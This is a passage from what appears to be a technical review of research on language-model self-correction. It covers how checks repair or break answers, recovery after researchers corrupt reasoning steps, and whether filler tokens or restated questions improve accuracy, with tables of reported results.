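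This may explain a well-known negative result. In 2024, Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to 200 school maths problems, and its score fell from 191 to 183. Reitich uses these totals to work out how many answers GPT-4 could have repaired or broken. Nine answers were wrong at first, so it repaired between 0 and 9 and broke eight more than it repaired, which is between 8 and 17.

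The pattern also appears in *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of questions on materials science. Across five models run without extended reasoning, self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better. It lowered accuracy by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, where there were fewer correct answers to make worse. In about 70% of the cases where an answer got worse, the model had mistakenly found a fault in a correct answer.

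Checking can also correct many more answers than it spoils. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results from models that solved problems a second time with a prompt to reconsider. In mathematics, 50,574 answers went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. On crosswords, the numbers were nearly equal, at 5,380 and 5,004.

Frequent self-correction doesn't necessarily mean high accuracy. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) compares several training methods and finds that some produce models that correct themselves often but have poor final accuracy. Models trained with the methods it proposes correct themselves less often and score higher, apparently because they are more selective about what they change.

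### Does checking again help?

If the rates stayed the same each round, the accuracy of the model in the first example would rise from 0.80 to 0.844, then to 0.874 and 0.894, and eventually level off at r / (r + b), or about 0.94. The better model lost accuracy because it started above this level. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses equivalent rates to build a theory of repeated correction, including its upper limit.

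Real models seem to level off much sooner. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised their answers up to five times but gained almost nothing after the first revision, probably because the first check catches the easy mistakes and the repair rate is lower for the rest.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. A DeepSeek model corrected 20% of its errors in one round and then hardly improved, while the weaker GPT-3.5 corrected 68% over three rounds. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. Recalculating can catch an arithmetic mistake but won't help if the model has misunderstood the problem.

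Checking, like voting, does little to correct errors that a model makes consistently, though it may do more for errors that a researcher inserts. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) asked a model to answer a problem without reasoning, then to solve the same problem with a full chain of thought. When the immediate answer was wrong, the chain of thought often reached the same wrong answer.

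Part of the difficulty is knowing which answers to change. In another experiment in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, researchers told the models whether each first answer was right, without revealing the solution. All five did better than when they reviewed their work unaided, with gains ranging from 1.1 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 for GPT-4o. Some of this gain may have come from the models no longer changing right answers.

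A model may repeat a mistake even after being told about it. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write trick questions that followed certain rules, such as not copying a published question. They then told the models which questions had failed and had them explain why before trying again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 81% of the categorised failures recurred in the same category. Weatherhead and colleagues think much of the improvement came from another chance to produce a valid question by luck.

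### Why train on traces full of checks?

Kang and colleagues tested whether checks that rarely change an answer are still useful as training material. They taught two ordinary language models to imitate the traces of reasoning models, using correct traces in which the reasoning model stated the right answer more than six times. They made six versions of the training data, cutting every trace at its first stated answer in one version, at its second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. Every version had 28 million tokens, so the one with the longest traces covered about half as many problems as the one with the shortest.

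When the traces came from Qwen3-8B, the models trained on the longest version scored 4.05 percentage points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain. The trained models also wrote about 5,600 more tokens of checks per response, but these added only 0.3 points. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the checks accounted for 1.15 points of a 3.8-point gain.

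Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra checks show the model several ways to solve the same problem. When a trace confirms an answer by a different method, the second method is redundant as a check but may still be worth learning. They didn't test this explanation directly.

Training the models on successful corrections did not make them better at correcting their own mistakes. Kang and colleagues varied, from none to all, the share of training traces in which a check had corrected a wrong answer. The models' chance of following a wrong answer with a right one stayed between about 4% and 6%, and accuracy changed by no more than 1.7 points.

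Redundant checks can therefore help a model learn a skill, even when they don't improve the answer being checked. The experiment didn't test whether the checks also protect the skill from later training.

### When good correction makes first answers matter less

Under an outcome reward, a mistake doesn't lower the reward if the model corrects it before giving its final answer. In *Confident First, Reflective Second*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive from the accounting above that, if r and b stay fixed, raising first-answer accuracy by one point raises final accuracy by only 1 − r − b points.

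If checking repairs 30% of wrong first answers (r = 0.30) and breaks 2% of right ones (b = 0.02), each additional point of first-answer accuracy raises final accuracy by 0.68 points. Of every 100 additional right first answers, checking would have repaired 30 anyway, and it will break 2. The better a model gets at repairing its mistakes, the less it gains from avoiding them. Rewarding the improvement between the first and final answers would be worse still. A right first answer would then change the expected reward by −(r + b), or −0.32, which would give the model an incentive to get its first answer wrong.

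Banzhaf and colleagues suspected something similar in evolved programs, where easy protection may discourage improvement.

Lin and colleagues looked for the effect in a model that answers multiple-choice questions about videos. The model gives a first answer based on a selection of frames, and can then keep that answer, look at the same frames again, or fetch new ones. They compared a version trained on an outcome reward with one trained by their own method, CoFiRe. Each pair of figures gives the accuracy of the first answer, then that of the final answer.

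| Training | Video-MME | MLVU | LongVideoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.4%, 60.1% | 65.9%, 65.5% | 58.3%, 57.6% |
| Outcome reward | 60.3%, 60.8% | 65.9%, 67.8% | 57.9%, 61.2% |
| CoFiRe | 64.2%, 64.5% | 69.9%, 71.2% | 62.3%, 65.2% |

The outcome reward made the model better at correcting itself, but its first answers did not improve on any of the three benchmarks. CoFiRe rewards the first answer separately, keeps the model close to answers it already gets right, and limits checking updates when they conflict with answering updates. It improved the first answers by about four points, and almost all of that gain carried over to the final answers.

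The weakened incentive is only part of the explanation. On Video-MME, rewarding the first answer separately raised its accuracy by 0.7 points, compared with 3.9 for the full method. The outcome reward in this experiment also included a bonus for each successful correction. A bonus of c further reduces the value of a right first answer, to 1 − r − b − c · r, so the experiment probably overstates the effect a plain outcome reward would have. Lin and colleagues used a single model and trained each version once.

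Penalizing the model more for changing right answers to wrong ones didn't solve the problem. When the penalty rose from 1.5 to 2, the model fetched new frames a third less often and its final accuracy fell.

Kang and colleagues found what looks like the opposite in mathematics. They compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The smaller model's first answers improved by 7.7 points and the larger model's by 4.6, while checks added only 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

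The two results are compatible if checks in mathematics rarely repair wrong answers. When checks repair 10% of wrong answers and break 1% of right ones, a right first answer raises the chance of a right final answer by 89 percentage points, compared with 100 without checks, so the incentive to get the first answer right is nearly as strong. The video model's checks had far more influence when it fetched new frames. In the CoFiRe version, they repaired 26% of the wrong answers on Video-MME and broke about 22% of the right ones, which would cut the benefit of a right first answer to about half on those questions.

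The new frames seem to explain the higher correction rate, because the video model repaired only 6.2% of its errors when it looked again at frames it had already seen. That is close to the 4% to 6% per check in the mathematics models that Kang and colleagues trained, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. A model solving a maths problem has no new frames to fetch, and most of its checks go over what it has already written.

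### Is it the checking or the length?

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* finds that, across ten reasoning models, longer traces and more reviewing are both associated with lower accuracy. But models write more when a problem is hard for them, so comparing all long traces with all short ones can't show whether extra checks, or extra length alone, improve accuracy.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, avoid part of this problem. They had 25 models answer the same questions many times, then paired shorter traces with traces that followed the same plan but were at least 1.5 times as long. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden. The table shows, for each of two judges, how many percentage points more accurate the longer traces were on MATH-500.

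| Models | Qwen judge | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Models not trained to reason | +0.4 | −2.4 |

The extra text made almost no difference for most reasoning models. The exceptions were the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Copies that other groups made from the same starting model and recipe did not benefit, so Wang and Reid attributed the effect to a peculiarity of DeepSeek's released weights. On the easier GSM8K, some models without reasoning training also improved, with Mistral-7B gaining 7.9 points.

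Wang and Reid then had a language model label the extra text in the longer traces, without telling it which answers were right. Restating and elaborating were no more common in pairs where only the longer trace was right than in pairs where only the shorter one was. In the distilled DeepSeek models, checking a result and testing it by substitution were both more common when only the longer trace was right. The independently trained reasoning models showed the same pattern for checking a result, even though their longer traces were no more accurate overall.

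The gains were therefore correlated with checking rather than length, but nobody added or removed checks to test whether they caused the gains. The comparison could also miss some of the checks' value. If a check leads the model to abandon its plan, the trace no longer matches the shorter one and will probably drop out of the comparison.

*Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) sorted common phrases in reasoning traces into types, such as checking, hedging and changing strategy. A check followed by a change of strategy was 2.1 times as common in correct traces as in incorrect ones, while one hedge after another was 1.4 times as common in incorrect traces. These figures don't show that changing strategy caused the success, but they fit the evidence that a check is more useful when it does something other than repeat the original reasoning.

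## Why do models recover when a step in their reasoning is deliberately corrupted?

Checking steps rarely correct the mistakes that models make on their own. But when researchers insert a mistake into a reasoning trace, many models still reach the right answer. Redundant steps may partly explain this recovery, though models can also recover without them.

Suppose a researcher changes line 2 of the pen problem from 6 × 7 = 42 to 6 × 7 = 48, and the model still answers 8 euros. It may have detected the mistake and fixed it, which is correction, or it may have worked out the answer again from the question without using the trace, which is bypass. Corrupting line 7 instead would be a harmless hit, like crossover hitting an intron. The model would need neither correction nor bypass, because line 7 only repeats a check and the answer is already in line 5.

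### One change per trace

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Alexander von Recum, Leander Girrbach and Zeynep Akata took correct reasoning traces from nine open models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, using 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine had solved. They cut each trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length, discarded everything after the cut and made one of seven changes at that point. The model that had written the trace then generated eight separate continuations from there.

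The researchers had a different model write the correct steps, wrong steps and false facts, then added them to the trace. The Wikipedia paragraph and the unrelated opening each replaced the last step before the cut, and random characters made that step unreadable. The paraphrase reworded everything before the cut. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer, averaged over the nine models.

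| Change | At 10% of the trace | At 90% of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step | 96.0% | 98.5% |
| Wrong step | 95.3% | 98.1% |
| False mathematical fact | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Random characters | 93.0% | 96.7% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 90.7% | 92.3% |
| Opening of an unrelated trace | 86.2% | 93.5% |
| Paraphrase | 86.5% | 96.3% |

The correct step serves as a control, because the model still has reasoning to do after it and can make mistakes. Compared with the correct step, a wrong step lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point at either position, and a false fact did no more harm than a wrong step. In most of these "recoveries", therefore, the change made no difference to whether the model succeeded.

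The control also helps explain why early changes did more harm than late ones. After a wrong step, the models did 2.8 points worse when the step came 10% of the way through the reasoning than when it came at 90%. The gap was almost as large after a correct step, at 2.5 points, so most of it probably reflects how much reasoning was left to do. Early paraphrases and unrelated openings lowered scores by 7 to 10 points more than late ones, so they seem to have been more harmful in themselves.

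Individual results sometimes differed greatly from the averages. EXAONE-Deep-32B recovered from an early unrelated opening only 49% of the time, while the smallest model succeeded after 82% of early wrong steps. QwQ-32B did worse when the Wikipedia paragraph came late (76.5% compared with 84.7%).

Von Recum and colleagues also had models continue one another's traces after a change 30% of the way through. QwQ-32B got most of its continuations right on 97.1% of problems when it took over from the smallest model. The smallest model did so on 67.1% of problems with QwQ's traces and 65.3% with its own. Recovery therefore depended mainly on which model was continuing, and any protection in QwQ's text raised the smallest model's score by only about two points.

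### Does doubt help a model recover?

After a change, the models often wrote something like "Wait, no". When a paragraph about slavery and the American Civil War appeared in a problem about a two-digit number, one model said it was a different subject and went back to the number. Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to label sentences that expressed doubt among the 20 after each change. In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after a change and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in traces that ended with the right answer.

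The paraphrases had the opposite effect. They removed many expressions of doubt, leaving them in only 6.8% of sentences. The models continued in this more confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of the sentences they wrote next. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that the models lost a signal to correct themselves and stopped reasoning too soon.

That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit every model. Paraphrasing shortened the traces of EXAONE-Deep-32B by 22% and those of QwQ-32B by 44%, yet both succeeded about 99% of the time. Llama-Nemotron-8B wrote traces more than three times as long after a paraphrase, and it succeeded only 80% of the time when the paraphrase came early. When GPT-5.1 compared 100 of the paraphrased mathematics traces with the originals, it judged 93 to be equivalent, so in a few, the paraphrase had probably removed or altered some of the reasoning as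 well as changing the tone.

Adding the word "Wait" after the change tests the effect of doubt more directly. On logic problems, it raised the success rate by 20.5 points after an early unrelated opening, but by only 0.9 points after an early wrong step. Most of the models had little room to improve after a wrong step, but the result still suggests that doubt mainly helps a model abandon an irrelevant subject.

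Recovering from a wrong step took little extra text. Models other than Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote about 16% more than in their original traces after a wrong step, 6% more after a correct step, and about 180% more after a Wikipedia paragraph. Phi-4's traces grew by roughly 400% even after a correct step, so their growth is a poor measure of recovery and inflates any average that includes them.

A model's own mistakes seem to cause much less doubt. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, gave four ordinary language models problems that each solved only some of the time. After every step, the models stated their confidence that everything so far was correct. When they made their first mistake, their average confidence was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by 10 points or more at fewer than 9% of Llama's mistakes and fewer than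 2% of the other models'.

Theron then edited the stated confidence. Setting it to 10% rather than 95% at the mistake raised the share of continuations that recovered by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The same edit after a correct step lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. The models could therefore repair some of their own mistakes when the text expressed doubt, but they rarely expressed it themselves at the right moment. Adding doubt everywhere would repair some solutions and break others.

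### Errors in steps the answer needs

Inserted errors do far more damage in some other experiments. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of solutions to school maths problems and asked them to finish. They altered the steps in five ways, testing each on 100 problems. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with unaltered steps.

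| Alteration | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | −18.0 | −58 | +1 |
| Change of units, such as minutes to seconds | −8.6 | −33 | −2 |
| False equation attributed to the problem's author | −2.8 | −7 | +1 |
| Skipped steps | −2.2 | −15 | 0 |
| Extra steps | −0.4 | −6 | +1 |

Calculation errors lowered accuracy by an average of 18 points, while a wrong step in von Recum and colleagues' experiment lowered it by less than one point. Several of the models given calculation errors were small, and not all were reasoning models. The solutions were also only a few steps long, and the wrong figure replaced the right one, so the error was likely to affect a number that the answer needed, with no correct version left in the text.

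Extra steps did almost no harm, but the experiment may underestimate how harmful irrelevant text can be, because the added text sometimes contained the answer. In one example, the question asks how old Rachel is, and the extra text mentions that she is 19 before the solution has worked this out.

In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) placed a single error in the first step of the reasoning, where an error is unlikely to be harmless. They also did not limit the test to problems the model could already solve. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B solved 41% of competition problems without an inserted error, but only 19% when its reasoning began with one. The model could write only about 1,000 tokens, which may have left it little room to start again.

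Training on flawed openings raised the figure from 19% to 24%. With 100 test problems, a difference of five problems could easily be chance. Even a real improvement might not extend to the model's own mistakes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training on inserted errors did not teach models to correct their own, even when the inserted errors covered a wide range of plausible mistakes.

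### Correction or bypass?

Three controls can help separate the explanations. If a model recovers by correcting the error later in its trace, ending the reasoning straight after the error should prevent recovery. If it bypasses the trace and starts again from the question, hiding the question should prevent recovery. If it recovers because the answer didn't depend on the corrupted step, a similar error in a calculation that the answer does depend on should do much more damage.

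In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried the controls that end the reasoning and hide the question. They started each trace with a mistake in the earliest plausible calculation, so few of the errors can have been harmless hits. In one problem, a woman collects 16 eggs a day, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. They inserted the error 3 + 4 = 6. DeepSeek's R1-32B carried the mistake through its trace and concluded that she earns $20, but then gave the correct final answer, $18.

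On GSM8K, the three R1 models reached the right answer after a wrong trace in 55% to 78% of cases, but they corrected the mistake within the trace in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the trace in 43% of cases. The next table shows how often the trace stayed wrong but the final answer was right.

| Condition | R1-32B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Model continues normally | 74.0% | 20.1% |
| Reasoning ends straight after the error | 80.1% | 80.5% |
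| Question hidden | 66.8% | 12.1% |
| Answer must begin "Based on my thinking above" | 62.6% | 12.2% |
| "Wait" added after the error | 30.3% | 3.0% |

The last row is lower because "Wait" led the models to correct more of the mistakes in the trace itself.

Both models recovered about 80% of the time without writing any more reasoning, so they did not need a correction in the trace. Further reasoning may even have hurt Qwen3-4B, which recovered in about 63% of cases when it continued normally, counting both kinds of recovery. With a different sampling setting, however, it recovered in 77%.

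Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction, but in their examples the correction is missing only from the reasoning trace and appears in the final answer. The final answer to the egg problem redoes the whole calculation, starting with 3 + 4 = 7, so the model could still reason in writing after the trace had ended.

R1-32B could have recovered by correcting the trace or by bypassing it. Hiding the question lowered its recovery rate by only seven points, so bypassing the trace cannot explain most of the recoveries in that condition. The trace still contained the numbers 3, 4 and 16, and the model could redo the sums from those. But it may have used the trace differently when it could also see the question. On the harder MATH-500, having the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above" lowered recovery from 53.8% to 32.2%, which suggests that some recoveries had depended on not following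 the trace. Memorized answers are an unlikely explanation, because R1-32B recovered nearly as often (71.6%) on new versions of the GSM8K problems with different numbers.

The researchers also looked for signs of error detection inside the models. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes at each token, while it wrote correct final answers, and subtracted the average after uncorrupted traces from the average after corrupted ones. Adding this difference to Qwen3-4B's activations raised its accuracy after inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. In some models, the words most closely associated with the difference included "Wait" and "Nope". A model's activations can therefore contain something like doubt that doesn't appear in the trace.

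Reasoning models can also be good at finding errors when asked to. When von Recum and colleagues gave QwQ-32B arithmetic solutions and asked for the first wrong step, it found the step 90% of the time, compared with 44% for the older GPT-4. On a word-sorting task, QwQ-32B found the first wrong step only 53% of the time.

The models in Phan and colleagues' experiment rarely recovered from their own mistakes. When no error was inserted, R1-32B's trace was wrong on 5.5% of GSM8K problems, and its final answer was right in only about 9% of those cases. Across four models and two benchmarks, that proportion never exceeded 11%. If an error is inserted into a sum the model would normally get right, such as 3 + 4, the model will probably get 7 on a second attempt, but it is more likely to repeat a mistake of its own.

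### Easy problems overstate recovery

Whether a model follows a corrupted step also depends on how hard the problem is for that model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step early, halfway or late in a correct trace, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They used school maths problems from GSM8K, exam questions from MMLU and harder reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer.

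| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The tasks differed in both difficulty and type of corruption, since the GSM8K traces had altered numbers and the others had misleading statements in words. Jia and Mu therefore tried both kinds of change on easy and hard arithmetic. Altered numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on the hard arithmetic. Misleading statements did so in 6.5% and 18.6% of cases, respectively. Varying the size of the numerical error changed the rate by at most four percentage points.

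The BIG-Bench Hard figures are probably too high, because automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong. In a random sample, human reviewers found that 24% of the continuations followed the error, compared with 44% under automatic scoring. But 24% is still higher than the reviewers' figures for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (zero).

The experiment provides much less evidence about how the models recovered. Jia and Mu had a language model decide whether each successful continuation had corrected the changed step or ignored it. Depending on the wording of the instructions, it classified between 4% and 89% of the same 15,336 continuations as ignoring the change. Two human reviewers agreed with each other on almost every case and found fewer corrections than the main set of labels contained. Any estimate of how often models correct an inserted error therefore depends heavily on the definition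 of a correction.

Von Recum and colleagues used 600 problems that even a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved, so most were probably easy for the larger models. A model can often find the answer to an easy problem again whatever happens to its trace. Choosing these problems made sense for isolating the effect of the change, but it means that the success rates of 95% and above do not apply to problems near the limit of a model's ability. Jia and Mu also started only from correct traces, so their figures may understate the damage too.

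### Harmless hits and introns

In their main experiment, von Recum and colleagues made one change to each trace, whatever its length. This is fixed-number variation, the condition under which introns protect working code. Redundant steps can therefore make a trace look more robust even if the model is no better at handling errors.

Suppose that corrupting a necessary step ruins the answer half the time, while corrupting a redundant step never does. Each test corrupts one step, located 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the trace. If the trace has 20 necessary steps followed by 5 redundant ones, the first four positions fall on necessary steps, and the answer is wrong in 40% of tests on average. If 80 redundant steps follow the same 20, only the 10% position falls on a necessary step, and the failure rate drops to 10%.

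Redundant steps protect the answer in the experiment because the single change researchers make to each trace may land on a step the answer doesn't need. As with introns, this advantage disappears if errors occur at a fixed rate per step, which is closer to how a model makes its own mistakes.

Redundant steps may account for many of the recoveries. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* reports a redundancy ratio above 90% for QwQ-32B on both of its benchmarks, so most changes to such a trace would come after the model could already have answered. However, the position of a change does not show how often this happened. Jia and Mu found that the share of wrong answers fell from 33.5% for early changes to 22.5% for late ones, which would be expected if late steps mattered less. But a late error also has fewer later steps to affect, and the correct steps in von Recum and colleagues' experiment produced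 a similar pattern without any error.

Redundant reasoning can also protect an answer by providing a backup. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) points out that if a trace contains k independent routes, each sufficient to reach the answer, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them. In the pen problem, the model could multiply 6 by 7 and subtract the result from 50, then solve it again by subtracting 7 from 50 six times. An error in one route would leave the other intact, as with the duplicated code in Haynes's programs. Unlike an intron, a backup could help even when errors occur at a fixed rate, provided the model doesn't make the same mistake in both routes and can tell which result to trust.

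A version of Stevenson's test could separate harmless hits from the other explanations. Researchers would add different amounts of redundant text to the same necessary steps, then corrupt either one step per trace or a fixed share of all steps. If the redundant text helped only when they corrupted one step per trace, harmless hits would explain the benefit.

None of these experiments varied both length and the number of errors. Von Recum and colleagues came closest by inserting up to five wrong steps into traces for logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 99.8% with one wrong step to 99.1% with five, while the smallest model's fell from 63.4% to 45.6%. But the wrong steps came in quick succession, starting 30% of the way through the trace. If QwQ could already answer correctly by then, all five may have been harmless.

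## Do filler tokens and restated text do any work?

A redundant step can absorb an error harmlessly only if the answer doesn't depend on it. Adding filler tokens, such as a row of dots, makes some models more accurate, so even text with no content must affect the computation in some way.

### How a dot can help

A language model passes every token through the same stack of layers. At each position, a layer can use what the layer below computed there and at all earlier positions. A filler token such as a dot carries no information about the problem, but it gives the model one more position at which to work on it, and later positions can use the result.

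Suppose Ana also buys 9 notebooks at 4 euros each, and the model has to state the total price without writing out any steps. Without filler, it must compute 6 × 7 and 9 × 4 and add them in the few positions before the answer. Filler dots could let it compute 42 at one dot and 36 at another, then add them at the answer, though the trace would show only dots before the total.

Writing "42" would also help because a written token goes back in at the first layer, so the next calculation can use every layer. If the model computes a value in layer 20 at a dot, later positions can use it only from layer 21 upwards. Filler therefore lets a model do more calculations in parallel, but doesn't let it do more of them in sequence.

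Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested whether filler dots improve a model's accuracy. They trained small models from scratch to decide whether any three two-digit codes in a list add up to 00, adding each digit position separately and keeping only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do. A list of 12 codes contains 220 possible trios but only 66 pairs, so a model can add one pair at each dot and then check in the next layer whether a third code completes it. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots, but without them it did badly on the longer lists even after five times as many training steps.

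Pfau and colleagues found that the dots helped only when the training data also included written solutions that split the problem into independent pairs. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not teach the model to use the dots. The researchers also note that two commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, had gained nothing from filler in earlier tests.

### Newer models and filler

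According to *Reading Between the Dots*, Ryan Greenblatt later found that recent commercial models benefit from filler without any training for it. On questions that link three facts, 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34%.

*Reading Between the Dots* extends the result to two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The models had to answer at once, with or without filler between the question and the answer. These are some of the largest gains for each task:

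| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Recall two facts and add them | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Recall two facts and add them | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Find a letter in the name of a city or chemical element | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Solve a chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
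| Solve a chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% |

The researchers also looked for the unwritten steps inside the models by converting the activations at each dot into the tokens they most resembled. For a question such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", the first number (74) tended to appear at the early dots and the second (6) at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When a model answered wrongly, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not.

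When another language model interpreted the decoded tokens, the method recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of the correct examples. For the equations, the same values appeared in much the same order of layers with and without dots, but the dots spread them over more positions. This fits the idea that filler gives the model more room for its usual computation rather than for hidden step-by-step reasoning.

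DeepSeek V3 could already solve some of the equation problems in a single pass, and the dots made it succeed more often. Each equation depends on the previous one, and filler doesn't add sequential steps, but the chain needed only about four operations and the model has roughly 60 layers.

### Why other experiments found nothing, or harm

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda tried 17 kinds of filler and compared 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026). The table shows how counting from 1 to 100 changed accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the models. Each prompt included ten solved examples, and the models could not write any reasoning.

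| Model | Five to seven nested operations | Multiplying four-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11.2 | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.7 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.8 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | −3.0 |

With 1,000 problems per test, the small losses could easily be due to chance, but the large gains could not. The gains depend on the task. Gemini already got 96% of the multiplication problems right, so it had little room to improve. Qwen solved only 11% of the nested problems without filler, and Baherwani and colleagues think the task was too hard for it. On a third task, counting the variables in a piece of code, Qwen did better with every kind of filler.

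The prompt and the kind of filler matter too. Random numbers and the digits of pi made Qwen worse at multiplication when the prompt had no solved examples, but better when it had ten examples containing the same filler. Some other kinds of filler helped without examples and did harm with them. In *Reading Between the Dots*, dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well for DeepSeek V3, but scrambling the numbers or letters lowered its score by about ten points.

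Differences in task and prompt may explain why DeepSeek V3 did better with dots in *Reading Between the Dots* but not in a test by Google researchers. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) padded prompts with dots and found no improvement in any of seven models. They used mostly standard benchmarks and told the models to ignore the dots. *Reading Between the Dots* used tasks with a few well-defined intermediate values and gave the models five examples of answers that followed filler.

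Filler tokens can raise or lower accuracy, depending on where they are placed and how many there are. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) tested models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The smallest gained up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions, while a 14-billion-parameter model hardly improved. Filler worked best just before the word "Answer:". Accuracy fell sharply when filler came after that word, probably because a model tends to follow a long row of dots with another dot. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy fell to between 20% and 30% in almost all cases, about what guessing among four options would give.

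Filler can also change how a model responds without giving it more useful computation. Lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced the multiplication score of Qwen3.5-397B from about 90% to nearly zero because the model wrote long answers instead of short ones. In another test, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from using any earlier text, including the question. The model still gained from filler when multiplying without examples, so that gain can't have come from working on the question at those positions. They suggest that the filler may have changed which parts of the prompt the model attended to, or just moved the answer to a different position.

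These results don't contradict the intermediate values found in DeepSeek and Kimi, because the models and tasks differed. But higher accuracy alone doesn't show that a model used filler as working space. Testing many kinds of filler and reporting the best one also tends to exaggerate the gain, which is why Baherwani and colleagues emphasise effects that recur across settings.

Training doesn't easily make filler more useful either. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B for correct answers and let it choose its own filler. The model soon strongly favoured certain kinds, such as colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet for multiplication, but filler gave it no lasting advantage in tests.

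### Why repeating the question is different

Restated text has a benefit that filler dots can't provide. A language model reads from left to right, so its activations at one word can't depend on later words. If a prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th, the model processes the whole list before it reaches the question. If the prompt is repeated, the second copy of the list comes after the first copy of the question, so the model can use the question while processing the list.

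Leviathan and colleagues repeated the prompt for seven models that were not using reasoning. This significantly improved results in 47 of 70 tests and significantly worsened them in none. On the list of names, one small Gemini model's score rose from 21% to 97%. Padding of the same length made no difference, so the gains came from the content of the repeated text. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in only five of 28 tests and hurt in one. Leviathan and colleagues expected this because reasoning often starts by restating the question.

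In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that three reasoning models restated the question in 71% to 86% of their traces on GSM8K. One distilled DeepSeek model was right 63.8% of the time when it restated the question and 57.2% when it didn't. This is weak evidence that restating helps, because the two groups of problems may have differed in difficulty.

They therefore intervened in traces that had led to a wrong answer and contained no restatement. They cut each trace in half and had the model continue, either directly or after a phrase about needing to look back at the question. The table shows how often the continuation was right.

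| Model | Continues directly | Looks back first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B before reasoning training | 10.6% | 10.6% |

The phrase often prompted the reasoning models to go back over the quantities in the problem. This is closer to protection than anything in the filler experiments, because it corrected answers that would probably have been wrong. But the phrase did not restate the question, and it may have worked by interrupting a bad line of reasoning, as "Wait" does. Hao and colleagues also started only from failures, so their experiment could not measure how often looking back might make a model abandon correct reasoning.

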